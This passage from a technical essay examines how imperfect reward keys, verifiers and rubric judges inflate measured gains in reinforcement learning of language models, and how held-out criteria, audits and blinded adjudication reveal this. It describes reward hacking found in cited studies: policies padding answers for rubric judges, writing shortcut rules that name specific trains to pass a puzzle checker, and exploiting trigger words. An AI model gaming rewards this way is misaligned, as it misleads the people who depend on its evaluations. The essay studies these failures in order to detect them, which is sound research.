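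This ranking is weak evidence because each arm had one seed and 50 test problems. The last-number arm's 14-point deficit to the untrained model is seven problems. The judge also scored only greedy outputs. On randomly sampled outputs, scored by the last number, the last-number arm beat the tag arm (0.325 against 0.282) but still trailed the lenient arm (0.343). The experiment shows at most that an accurate scoring rule isn't always the best reward.

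### Partial credit

Some rewards also give credit for incomplete or partly correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. One reward required an exact match with a reference answer. A second used F1 to give credit for words shared with the reference. The third did the same, but gave 0.1 to well-formed answers with no shared words.

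| Reward | Highest training reward, one seed | Highest training exact-match rate, same seed | Exact match on the evaluation suite, mean of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.216 | 21.6% | 27.1% |
| Word overlap | 0.314 | 21.9% | 30.5% |
| Word overlap with 0.1 floor | 0.358 | 20.5% | 30.7% |

The arm with the floor had the highest training reward but the lowest exact-match rate, because its reward gives credit for well-formed wrong answers. A higher training reward therefore needn't mean more correct answers, though the exact-match rates differ by only 1.4 points, which is too little to show that the floor made the model worse. At the first measurement, the three arms had nearly equal exact-match rates (4.5% to 4.8%), but their average rewards already differed by a factor of 2.5.

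In the last column, the criterion-aligned arm scores lowest on its own criterion. It came last with all three seeds when Jayadas and colleagues compared the arms' best results from the first 180 steps. On questions that require several linked facts, 22.8% of its outputs ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% for the word-overlap arm and 5.0% for the arm with the floor. Among outputs that finished after two searches, it was the most accurate of the three. Finishing more often would be a real improvement, because its unfinished outputs contained no answer, whereas Lyu's base models had put their answers in the wrong place.

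Jayadas and colleagues suggest that exact matches were so rare that most groups of five outputs earned no reward and therefore gave no gradient, but they didn't record the data needed to check this. The exact-match arm may also just learn more slowly, since one of its runs recovered to 31.8% with more training.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) used a staged reward for Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that proves whether a program meets a formal specification. A program earned 1 if it passed verification and 0.1 if it only compiled. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average reward on validation problems from 0.022 to 0.581.

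Partial credit can explain little of that rise. If v is the share of programs that pass verification and b the share that build but fail verification, the average reward is v + 0.1b. Since v and b can't add up to more than 1, a reward of 0.581 requires v to be at least 0.534. Most of the reward therefore came from programs that the verifier proved correct against their specifications.

The specifications were the bigger problem. Tan inspected outputs for five validation problems and found that some specifications required very little. One accepted any non-negative number, so the model returned zero, which is a false positive. Another included a function that computed the required area of a farm, and the model called it. That program returns the right area, so it belongs in T if the task is to return the area, but it is weak evidence that the model can write the calculation. Tan also saw outputs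 settle into templates that built but did not pass verification.

Tan then used a language model to filter out tasks with unfaithful or revealing specifications and trained again. The reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The drop from 0.581 doesn't measure inflation, because the filter also removed easy tasks and Tan drew the new set from more sources.

A later run with a 30-billion-parameter model shows the stages separately. The model had to return its code in JSON, a structured text format, and could try each task up to four times. The table gives approximate rates for validation attempts, calculated from Tan's reported rates.

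| Stage | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 30% | 98–99% |
| Builds, given valid JSON | 17% | 68% |
| Passes verification, given that it builds | 20–40% | 15% |
| **Passes verification, overall** | **1–2%** | **10%** |

The overall rate rose because far more programs reached the verifier, not because a larger share of them passed. The model didn't necessarily become worse at proofs, since the programs that built early on may have been for easier tasks, and unsolved tasks add more failed attempts to the average. A program must compile to be correct, so much of the improvement in building is real progress, unlike moving a finished answer into a box.

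### Gains without any correctness signal

Shao and colleagues trained models with a random reward, giving each output a 1 with probability one half. This reward contains no information about format or correctness, and its Youden's index is zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with this reward, while Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse.

One explanation is a side effect of GRPO, which clips its updates to limit how far each one can change the policy. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that this clipping can amplify habits the model already has. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar effect in a much simpler problem with two equally good actions, where GRPO came to favour whichever action was more likely at the start.

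Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while reasoning, although it can't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of outputs with code and 28.0% of those without. Code appeared in 65% of its outputs before training and in over 90% afterwards. If those accuracies stayed fixed, even using code every time would add only 11.5 points, so a shift towards code can't explain the whole gain.

Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards produced only small, unstable gains, which the paper attributes to learning the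 format.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found larger gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic, so leaked test questions can't explain every case. They also prove that changing which answers count as correct doesn't change the distribution of training runs if rewards are independent of the answers and nothing else in training uses the correct answers. Any improvement must then come from the starting model, the prompts and the way the algorithm updates the weights.

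They trained versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its development. For a version from the end of main pre-training, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. For a slightly later version, which had started training on more selective data, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting accuracy of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, finishing between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. A single successful run is therefore poor evidence, and choosing the best run by its test score means using the correct answers again.

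Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its mathematics instruction, some runs still improved a lot, and accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction told the model to solve a problem and to put the answer on a marked line, so this test can't separate better arithmetic from better formatting. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned a more reliable way of producing answers it could already reach.

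If random rewards also raise a model's score, the gain isn't evidence of a good reward key, though the model may still give more correct answers than before. When almost any reward improves a model on a benchmark, two very different keys may produce similar scores on it. A random-reward arm with several seeds shows when this is happening.

### Weak baselines and extra attempts

A low starting score also makes training look more effective. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. The papers' starting scores were often much lower, partly because of poor prompts and answer extraction. In several cases, the trained model scored below the properly evaluated untrained one. Some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples.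 Chandak and colleagues admit this isn't an entirely fair comparison, but argue that a trained model should still beat a baseline that requires no training.

A better prompt can raise a model's score more than training does. Jayadas and colleagues raised their untrained search model's exact-match score about 11-fold by changing the prompt, and training then raised it up to 3.8-fold. They made the prompt change before comparing rewards, so the untrained model also benefited from it.

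Allowing more attempts can also raise a score. Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each question on any attempt, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@8 is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Comparing a trained model's pass@8 with the base model's pass@1 could therefore show a 63-point gain even if training didn't change the model's behavior. Averaging the scores of many single attempts doesn't inflate the result this way.

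Tu and colleagues rescored published models under matched conditions, averaging accuracy over 32 attempts per question. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Open-RS3-1.5B's score fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, while DAPO-Qwen-32B's rose from 50.0% to 51.6%. They note that the random seed and decoding settings alone can move scores on such small tests by 3 to 5 points. They recommend plotting accuracy against the number of attempts for both models, with at least three seeds.

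Scores should also be compared using the same decoding method. In the GSM8K experiment, the untrained model scored about 44% with greedy decoding and 26.5% with random sampling. That difference is more than twice the largest gain from training on the same last-number measure.

Tan's comparison of the two Dafny systems mixes different models, metrics and numbers of attempts. The thesis describes a rise in the "verified pass rate" from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the first figure is the smaller model's average staged reward on one attempt, and the second is the larger model's success rate within four attempts. Tan cautions that the difference doesn't isolate the effect of extra attempts. Before training, the larger model solved 5.4% of tasks within four attempts, so its gain on the same metric is 25.7 percentage points.

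## Scoring with a criterion that was not trained on

Matching the extractor, the number of attempts and the decoding method makes two scores comparable, but both still contain the scoring criterion's errors. The usual remedy is to score the trained policy with a held-out criterion, as Zhang did with the extra tests for the weak-test arm. This works only if the held-out criterion doesn't repeat the errors of the first.

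### When two criteria confirm each other

In the invented example for "to speak softly", training on E raised the score from 60% to 93% and correctness from 70% to 77%. Suppose we score the same answers with two more thesauruses. Thesaurus A has the same source as E, and thesaurus B has a different one.

| Criterion | Accepted words | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
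| E | whisper, murmur, mumble, rustle | 60% | 93% | 33 |
| Thesaurus A | whisper, murmur, rustle | 50% | 83% | 33 |
| Thesaurus B | whisper, murmur, breathe | 60% | 67% | 7 |
| T | whisper, murmur, mumble, breathe | 70% | 77% | 7 |

Thesaurus A was not used for reward, yet it shows the same 33-point gain as E because it also accepts *rustle* and rejects *breathe*. Thesaurus B shows the true gain of 7 points. B wrongly omits *mumble*, which makes its scores 10 points too low, but this doesn't affect the gain because the policy answered *mumble* 10% of the time both before and after training.

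Close agreement with the first criterion is a poor reason to choose the second. A agrees with E on 90% of the untrained policy's answers, and B on only 60%.

Two good criteria will agree fairly often, because both accept many correct answers and reject many wrong ones. The trouble starts when they agree more than that. Among correct answers, the ones that E accepts should be no more likely to pass the second criterion than the ones that E rejects, and the same should hold among wrong answers. Statisticians call this conditional independence. With H for the second criterion:

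P(H accepts | E accepts, answer correct) = P(H accepts | answer correct)

P(H accepts | E accepts, answer wrong) = P(H accepts | answer wrong)

Thesaurus A clearly fails the second line. It accepts every wrong answer that E accepts, but only a third of the untrained policy's wrong answers overall, because a third of them are *rustle*.

Mroueh's ideal update depends only on whether E accepts an answer, so if this condition holds on an item, the update leaves H's error rates there unchanged. If those rates are also the same on every item, H understates the gain in correctness, as any criterion with constant error rates does. A smaller gain on H than on E therefore doesn't prove that the gain on E was inflated, since H may just be noisy.

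### Metric interference in translation

Machine translation has many metrics that could serve as a second criterion, but most of them are related. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro et al., 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for building a system with a metric and then evaluating it with the same metric or a related one.

In the main experiment, a translation model with 7 billion parameters wrote 20 candidate translations of each sentence. A metric then selected the candidate that scored best on average when the other candidates served as references, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The model's weights did not change. The table shows results for English to Chinese. COMET, BLEURT and CometKiwi are neural networks trained on human ratings. chrF measures overlap with a reference, as BLEU does, but compares characters instead of words.

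| How the system chose translations | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no metric | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| Selection with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| Selection with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| Selection with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

Selecting outputs with COMET, BLEURT or chrF produced the highest score on whichever of these metrics was used. BLEU was the exception, as selecting with it scored 44.34 on BLEU, slightly below greedy decoding. Selecting with COMET raised the CometKiwi score but lowered the chrF score by 3.5 points. Either metric could mislead as a check on COMET. CometKiwi may share COMET's errors because the two have similar designs and training data, while chrF penalises any rewording, including a good one.

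To separate these explanations, the researchers examined an improvement that no metric had guided, the step from the 7-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter version, both with greedy decoding. COMET and chrF scores moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When the researchers instead selected translations with COMET, this fell to about 63%, and for roughly a third of sentences the new translation scored higher on COMET but not on chrF. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET scores in the same way, though less strongly, even though COMET played no part in the selection.

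Human scores show the same pattern. At a 2024 translation competition, a system that used COMET for selection ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation. In English to Chinese, COMET also scored this system higher relative to GPT-4, which hadn't used COMET, than human evaluators did.

Interference was milder when a metric influenced only the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 examples selected with a metric from a pool of 10 million. Each metric again gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. But on all nine metrics, including chrF and BLEU, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection beat one trained on a random sample, so that improvement was probably real. They didn't test reinforcement learning, so the size of the interference in that setting is unknown.

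### Correcting the score instead of replacing it

The same paper proposes a correction, MINTADJUST, that needs no human judgements. For COMET, it works as follows:

1. Take translations from a system that didn't use COMET, and score each one with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
3. Score the affected system's translations with the other metrics, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

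If COMET overrates a translation and the other metrics don't, the prediction is lower than COMET's score. The method assumes that the evaluator knows which metric interfered and has translations from an unaffected system. It also assumes that the normal relation between the metrics holds for good translations by the affected system, and that the other metrics are less distorted than COMET. The last assumption is a weaker form of the condition for a second criterion. If all the other metrics shared COMET's errors, the prediction would contain those errors.

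Each method's score measures how well its ranking of systems matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. Over all pairs that included the affected system, MINTADJUST scored 0.8278 and uncorrected COMET 0.8277. Among the best systems, they scored 0.685 and 0.678. A version built from reference-based metrics and translations by all the other systems reached 0.866, but it was the best of many variants on the same test data. Replacing COMET with another single metric didn't help. The strongest one tested scored 0.822 over all pairs, slightly below COMET.

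### Judges and rubrics

No program can check an answer to an open-ended question about, say, a patient's symptoms, so developers write a rubric, a weighted list of things that a good answer should contain or avoid. A language model, called the verifier or judge, checks which items an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. This reward can be wrong because the verifier misapplies an item or because the rubric leaves out something important.

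In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two faults by changing one part of the scoring at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the trained models' answers with the same rubrics, so any difference between the verifier's score and the panel's must come from how they applied the rubric. The panel isn't fully independent of the verifiers, since GPT-5.4 and both verifiers are OpenAI models.

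Every 25 training steps, they calculated the weighted share of the verifier's newly credited rubric items that all three panel judges rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. In medical runs with the weak verifier, the share rose for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies as it had for the smallest policy.

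These percentages overstate how much of the total reward was false, because they cover only new credits. The false share of new credits can rise because the verifier makes more mistakes or because the policy runs out of items it can learn to satisfy. On medical questions, the panel's score for the weak-verifier policy rose from 0.246 to a peak of 0.379 at step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. The policy had therefore improved on the rubric, but the verifier's score continued to rise after the panel's score peaked.

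The second comparison used the same panel of three judges without the rubric. The panel had preferred the strong-verifier medical policy to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but it preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Answers nearly tripled in length. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' average rating for completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, while factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of some content, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted material.

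This is good evidence that the rubrics rewarded padding, but weaker evidence that the policy became less accurate. The instructions asked the judges without a rubric to rate conciseness and count false claims. A long answer can contain more false claims than a short one even if the same share of its claims is false. Whether the policy's semantic correctness fell depends on whether T requires an answer with no false claims or one whose claims are mostly true.

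Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. The policy answers questions with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to give such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs it tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in that score. The proof by Moya and colleagues rules out monitors that use only the training record, but it doesn't cover this measure, which also uses the rubric's text. The measure can't reveal faults in the rubric itself.

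### Whether a panel is independent

A panel reduces the influence of any one judge, but it helps less if its members make the same mistakes. On medical answers, each judge on the panel agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of rubric items. The judges agreed much less closely with medical experts. The panel's unanimous rejections scored 80.5 out of 100 for agreement with the experts' labels, compared with 80.2 for the strong verifier and 76.3 for the weak one. These results don't prove that the judges share errors, because the measures and the graded answers differ, and experts also disagree with each other. But they do mean that the panel isn't clearly right when it disagrees with the strong verifier.

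Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which the training and evaluation judges clearly shared errors. Policies trained with reasoning models as judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge held back for evaluation, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trains policies on the combined verdicts of several judges. This may give a better reward, but the panel then loses its value as a check, so evaluating those policies would require other judges. Experimenters can also plant errors instead of guessing which ones are shared. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts chosen biases into a rubric verifier, so the experimenter knows in advance which errors training might exploit.

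### Why a cheap verifier can still train a good policy

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) later used almost the same design and reached a more reassuring conclusion. The experiment trained Qwen3 policies of up to 8 billion parameters with 12 verifiers. The questions came from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians, and PRBench, which covers law and finance. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, none of which had supplied any reward, scored the finished policies.

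Training the 8-billion-parameter policy with the inexpensive verifier Gemma 4 26B gave scores that averaged 1 point below those from the best verifier in each setting. It achieved 95% of the available improvement, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the scoring judges. The researchers chose Gemma after seeing these results, so it may do less well elsewhere. Training with the cheapest verifier, GPT-OSS-20B, achieved only 46% of the available improvement on the mixed HealthBench questions. Training with a very weak verifier, LFM2 24B, lowered the smallest policy's score on hard HealthBench questions from 8% to 3% and shortened its answers to about one token.

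The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest because they address different questions. Mahmoud and colleagues ask whether the training reward overstates the panel's score, while Plesner and colleagues ask which verifier leads to the highest final score. A verifier that overstates a policy's progress can still train a good one. Smaller verifiers aren't necessarily weak. On hard HealthBench questions, Gemma 4 26B agreed with the scoring judges on 79% of rubric items, compared with 82% for GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier in the earlier experiment.

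The length of training may explain more. Plesner and colleagues measured their HealthBench policies after 100 steps and their PRBench policies after 50, while the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues lasted more than 450. Those longer runs also have HealthBench scores along the way, from a judge outside both the training and the panel:

| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier | Difference in points |
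|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% | 0 |
| 50 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 0.0 |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% | 1.2 |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% | 1.0 |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% | 3.9 |

If Mahmoud and colleagues had stopped at step 100, they too would have found that the weak verifier lowered the score by only about a point. The two experiments used a similar number of questions per step, but their policies, training data and other settings differed, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Neither paper repeated its runs with controlled random seeds, so small differences between verifiers could be due to chance.

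Plesner and colleagues used rubrics for all their scoring, so they also couldn't have detected faults that appear only when judges work without one. Their PRBench answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit. They say they can't tell whether the extra length was useful and that they ran no dedicated test for reward hacking. Their results support using cheap verifiers to raise rubric scores over a short run, but don't show how much of the rise reflects better correctness.

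### The same task under different names

Changing a task's surface while keeping its logic can also provide a second criterion. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this with train puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. A model sees which trains go east and what their cars look like, and must write a rule that explains the pattern. In a simple case, where train0 has a red car and goes east and train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

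The original check tests only whether the rule gives the right direction for each listed train. The answer "train0 goes east" passes, although it isn't a general rule. The second check renames the trains and cars, leaves their colours and other properties alone, and applies the same answer to the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still works, but the answer about train0 fails because no train has that name any more. An answer that passes the original check but fails the second is a shortcut, so its original pass was a false positive.

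The table covers the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column is the number of shortcuts plus the number of puzzles solved under the renamed check, since a rule that passes the renamed check also passes the original one.

| Model | Solved under the renamed check | Shortcuts | Would pass the original check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
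| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 2% |

Under the original check, GPT-5-nano would beat GPT-5 by 26 points. Under the renamed check, it solves almost nothing.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR, because none of the models they classify as trained without it used any. But both OLMo-3 models were trained with RLVR and used no shortcuts, and GPT-5-mini used none at low reasoning effort. Helff and colleagues also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

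Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and the other with the renamed check. In the first run, the scores on the two checks began to diverge around step 250. By the end, the original check gave about 3.5 points more than the renamed one, out of a maximum reward of 10. In the second run, the two scores stayed close. They ran each condition only once, but the late and steady divergence is hard to attribute to chance.

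Renaming changes only the check, while the task and the model's answer stay the same, so a difference in score can't be explained by the new test measuring a new skill. But it catches only errors that depend on names. A rule that fits the listed trains by coincidence, such as "has a red car" when the intended pattern concerns length, passes both checks. Other faults need different changes to the check. To find such faults before training starts, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) runs a verifier on many test inputs and looks for wrong answers that it accepts, such as programs that print the expected output without implementing the function.

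### Audit tests in schools

Education researchers faced the same problem when schools began to prepare pupils for particular tests. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied a US school district that had replaced one standardised test with another. Third-grade mathematics scores dropped under the new test, then recovered over the next few years. The researchers then gave a sample of pupils the old test, which teachers no longer prepared them for. These pupils scored about half a school year below the district's official results on the new test. The recovery apparently came more from familiarity with the new test than from better mathematics.

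A test used in this way is called an audit test. Koretz and Barron (1998) used the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no consequences for schools, to audit Kentucky's state test. Mathematics gains on the state test were several times as large as gains on the national one.

The standard objection is that an audit test may measure something different from the original test. If a state wants pupils to explain their reasoning and the audit test scores only answers, better explanations will raise the state score but not the audit score, and that difference isn't inflation. The objection is relatively weak for Kentucky, because the state had based much of its test's content on the national framework. It is stronger for the judges without a rubric, who rated conciseness when the rubric mostly rewarded coverage, and for chrF, which measures closeness to one reference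 translation.

The larger translation model improved on the smaller one without using COMET or chrF, and the two metrics mostly agreed about the improvement. This suggests that they measure something in common, so a difference in what they measure is a less likely explanation for their sharper disagreement after selection with COMET.

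## Experimental designs that separate the two

Researchers can confirm that a held-out criterion has different errors from the one used in training only if they know which answers are correct. One solution is to choose a task for which a program can list every correct answer.

### A task with an exact answer set

Chen and colleagues built such a task from the whole numbers 1 to 100. Each question gives a range and a rule, such as "between 20 and 80 that is divisible by 3 or by 5", and asks for one number that fits. A program works out all the correct numbers, an average of about ten per question. The rest of the design follows the synonym experiment. One arm of Qwen2.5-3B trained on these exact sets of correct numbers, the other trained on lists written by the 14-billion-parameter model, and both were scored against the exact sets. The arms trained on 100 questions and were evaluated on 60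 different ones.

| | Numbers | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 88.8% | 56.7% |
| Trained on the model-written key | 95.3% | 72.6% |
| Trained on the criterion | 97.2% | 91.1% |
| Gap in points | 1.9 | 18.5 |
| Share of the criterion's answers that the model-written key contains | 92.6% | 50.7% |
| Gap as a share of the possible improvement | 17% | 43% |

The program makes no mistakes, so E equals T, and the gap is good evidence that errors in a reward key can make the trained policy less correct.

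Comparing the two experiments doesn't show how much of the synonym gap is real. The 16.6-point difference between their gaps (18.5 minus 1.9) is not a reliable estimate of inflation, because the experiments differ in more than the accuracy of the criterion. The model-written key was much better for numbers, so it had fewer errors to pass on. The untrained policy was also already right 88.8% of the time, so no key could have added more than 11.2 points. The synonym gap is still larger in the last row of the table, which allows for this limit. The reason could be the worse key, the faulty criterion or the different task.

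Chen and colleagues measured the number key's quality on the 60 held-out questions, but the policy trained on the key's lists for the other 100. Both sets use the same eight kinds of rule, so the quality is probably similar. Chen and colleagues also replaced any empty list with the smallest correct number, which made the key slightly better than the one the model wrote.

The reward depends on the first whole number in the reply. If the evaluation also scores that number, an untrained model that begins by repeating the range would be marked wrong even if it then gave a correct number. Part of the rise from 88.8% could therefore come from a change in format, which scoring with a common extractor would reveal. The gap between the arms is less affected because both arms trained with the same extraction rule.

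This design also can't produce inflation, because E equals T. To measure inflation, a researcher has to put known errors into the criterion. The arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues came close to doing this. Each arm trained on its own faulty checker, and an exact checker measured its accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the exact checker as the reward, 64.3% when the word "Certainly" was enough to earn reward, and 0.6% when "python" was. Scores from the faulty checkers would have hidden most of this loss of accuracy. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it.

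The number task would allow a milder version. Suppose the criterion counts a number as prime if it is 2, 3 or 5, or if it is larger than 5 and not divisible by any of them. Up to 100, this rule is wrong only about 49, 77 and 91. One arm would train on the faulty rule and another on the true primes, and the experimenter would score both arms under both rules. The experimenter could then count every false positive and calculate the inflation exactly. The result would apply only to that error, though, and the errors in real criteria may be easier or harder to learn.

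### Blinded adjudication

No program can decide which synonyms are correct, so people have to judge them. A fair procedure has five steps:

1. Sample answers from each arm and from the untrained policy, both inside and outside the criterion.
2. Remove the arm's name and the criterion's verdict, then shuffle the answers.
3. Have two people judge each answer separately under written rules, with "correct", "wrong" and "unclear" as the options.
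4. Report how often they agreed before they discuss any disagreements.
5. Weight the results by how often each arm gives answers inside and outside the criterion.

Hiding which experimental arm produced an answer prevents a judge from favouring the result they expect. The criterion's verdict should also be hidden, because a judge who knows that WordNet lists *pilot* as a synonym may defer to WordNet. The written rules also need to specify whether a synonym must fit the example sentence as well as the definition.

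If s is an arm's measured score, the last step is:

correctness = s × (share correct inside the criterion) + (1 − s) × (share correct outside it)

The number of judgements depends on the precision required. For a share p estimated from n independent answers, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). It is widest when p is one half. Setting the margin to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² = 384.2

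so 385 answers per arm are enough to estimate any share to within 5 points. The difference between two arms has a wider margin, up to about 7 points, because both estimates contribute error.

Sampling the two groups separately makes better use of the judges' time. In the synonym experiment, only 27.4% of the model-key arm's answers were outside the synset, so a 5-point error in the share of those answers that are correct would change the arm's estimated correctness by 1.4 points. The same error would change the criterion-aligned arm's estimate by 0.4 points.

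Answers inside the synset have more weight, since a 5-point error in the share that are correct would change the estimates by 3.6 and 4.6 points. That share is probably high, and the margin of error shrinks as a share approaches 100%. If it is 95%, an estimate from 385 judgements would be accurate to within 2.2 points. Four samples of 385, two from each arm, would then give the gap in correctness to within about 3 points, which is precise enough to tell a gap of 18 points from one of 10.

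These figures treat every answer as independent evidence, but repeated answers aren't independent. Chen and colleagues found that the trained policies' 32 answers to a synonym question contained only about one distinct accepted word on average, so drawing many answers to the same question would mostly mean judging the same word again. Drawing one per question would yield at most 360 answers from a single policy, and fewer from outside the synset. It would be better to judge each distinct pair of question and word once, then weight the verdict by how often each arm gave that answer. This also ensures that the same answer gets the same verdict in both arms.

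Raw agreement between judges can overstate their reliability because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two judges each accept 90% of answers and agree on 90%. If each accepted 90% at random, they would agree on 82%, so Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A study should report both raw agreement and kappa. It should also show how the gap between the model's score and semantic correctness changes if unclear answers count as correct or as wrong.

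Judges' random mistakes shrink the gap, just as a checker's random mistakes do. Mistakes that the judges share with the criterion are more serious, because the judges would then confirm the criterion's errors.

Chen and colleagues propose a small blinded check for a different dataset, 43,227 scored questions from a school assessment system. A commercial grading model had attributed 316 answer-key errors to omissions and 33 to extras. When it graded the same fill-in questions again, it repeated only 25% of its failing verdicts. They suggest having two people classify 50 to 100 of the failures without seeing the model's labels. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to check whether omissions account for most of the errors, but not for most comparisons between experimental arms.

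Adjudication measures correctness directly, but it doesn't explain why one arm is less correct than the other. The cause could be omissions or extras in that arm's key, or slower learning.

### Scoring every arm with every key

The arms' reward keys can also serve as scoring rules for each other. In crossed scoring, every key scores every arm. With two arms, this gives two gaps: the criterion-aligned arm's lead on the criterion and its lead on the other arm's key. From these come two summary numbers:

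average arm effect = (lead on the criterion + lead on the other key) ÷ 2

alignment advantage = (lead on the criterion − lead on the other key) ÷ 2

The alignment advantage is a statistical interaction, meaning that the size of the lead depends on which key is used for scoring. In the synonym experiment, the lead is 18.5 points on the synset and, by the earlier reconstruction, 2.5 points on the model-written key. The average arm effect is therefore 10.5 points and the alignment advantage is 8.0. Together they equal the published gap of 18.5 points.

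It is tempting to treat the 10.5 points as the gain in correctness and the 8.0 as inflation. To see why neither is right, consider how much each kind of answer counts towards the two numbers:

| Answer | Weight in the average arm effect | Weight in the alignment advantage |
|---|---|---|
| On both keys | 1 | 0 |
| On the criterion only | ½ | +½ |
| On the other key only | ½ | −½ |
| On neither key | 0 | 0 |

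The average arm effect counts an answer on both keys as fully correct, an answer on one key as half correct and any other answer as wrong. It matches the gap in correctness if answers in these three groups are right 100%, 50% and 0% of the time, and otherwise only by coincidence.

Errors that both keys share do not affect the alignment advantage. Suppose both keys wrongly list *rustle*, and the criterion-aligned arm outputs it 14 points more often than the other arm. All 14 points count toward the average arm effect and look like better performance. An experiment could therefore have no alignment advantage even though the gap between its arms is badly inflated.

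The alignment advantage can also include real improvement. When the criterion-aligned arm answers *copy* less often than the other arm, its relative correctness improves, but half of that difference counts as alignment advantage.

Crossed scoring is still worth doing, because it needs only stored answers and the existing keys. Chen and colleagues also had model-written lists for the held-out synonym questions, so they could have scored both arms on those lists. If the arms rank differently under the two keys, a claim that one arm is better overall needs other evidence. If the ranking stays the same, it doesn't depend on which of the two keys is used, although it could still depend on an error they share. Adding a key from another source, which neither arm trained on, makes a shared error less likely.

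### Damaging the key on purpose

The model-written synonym key has both omissions and extras, so we can't tell from the 18.5-point gap which did more harm. An experimenter could find out by making versions of the criterion with only omissions or only extras, while always scoring with the original.

The two existing synonym keys already contain what this needs. Keeping only the words that are on both keys gives a true subset of the synset, with all the omissions and none of the extras. Combining the keys gives the extras without the omissions. For the earlier example about making copies of a painting, the four reward keys would be:

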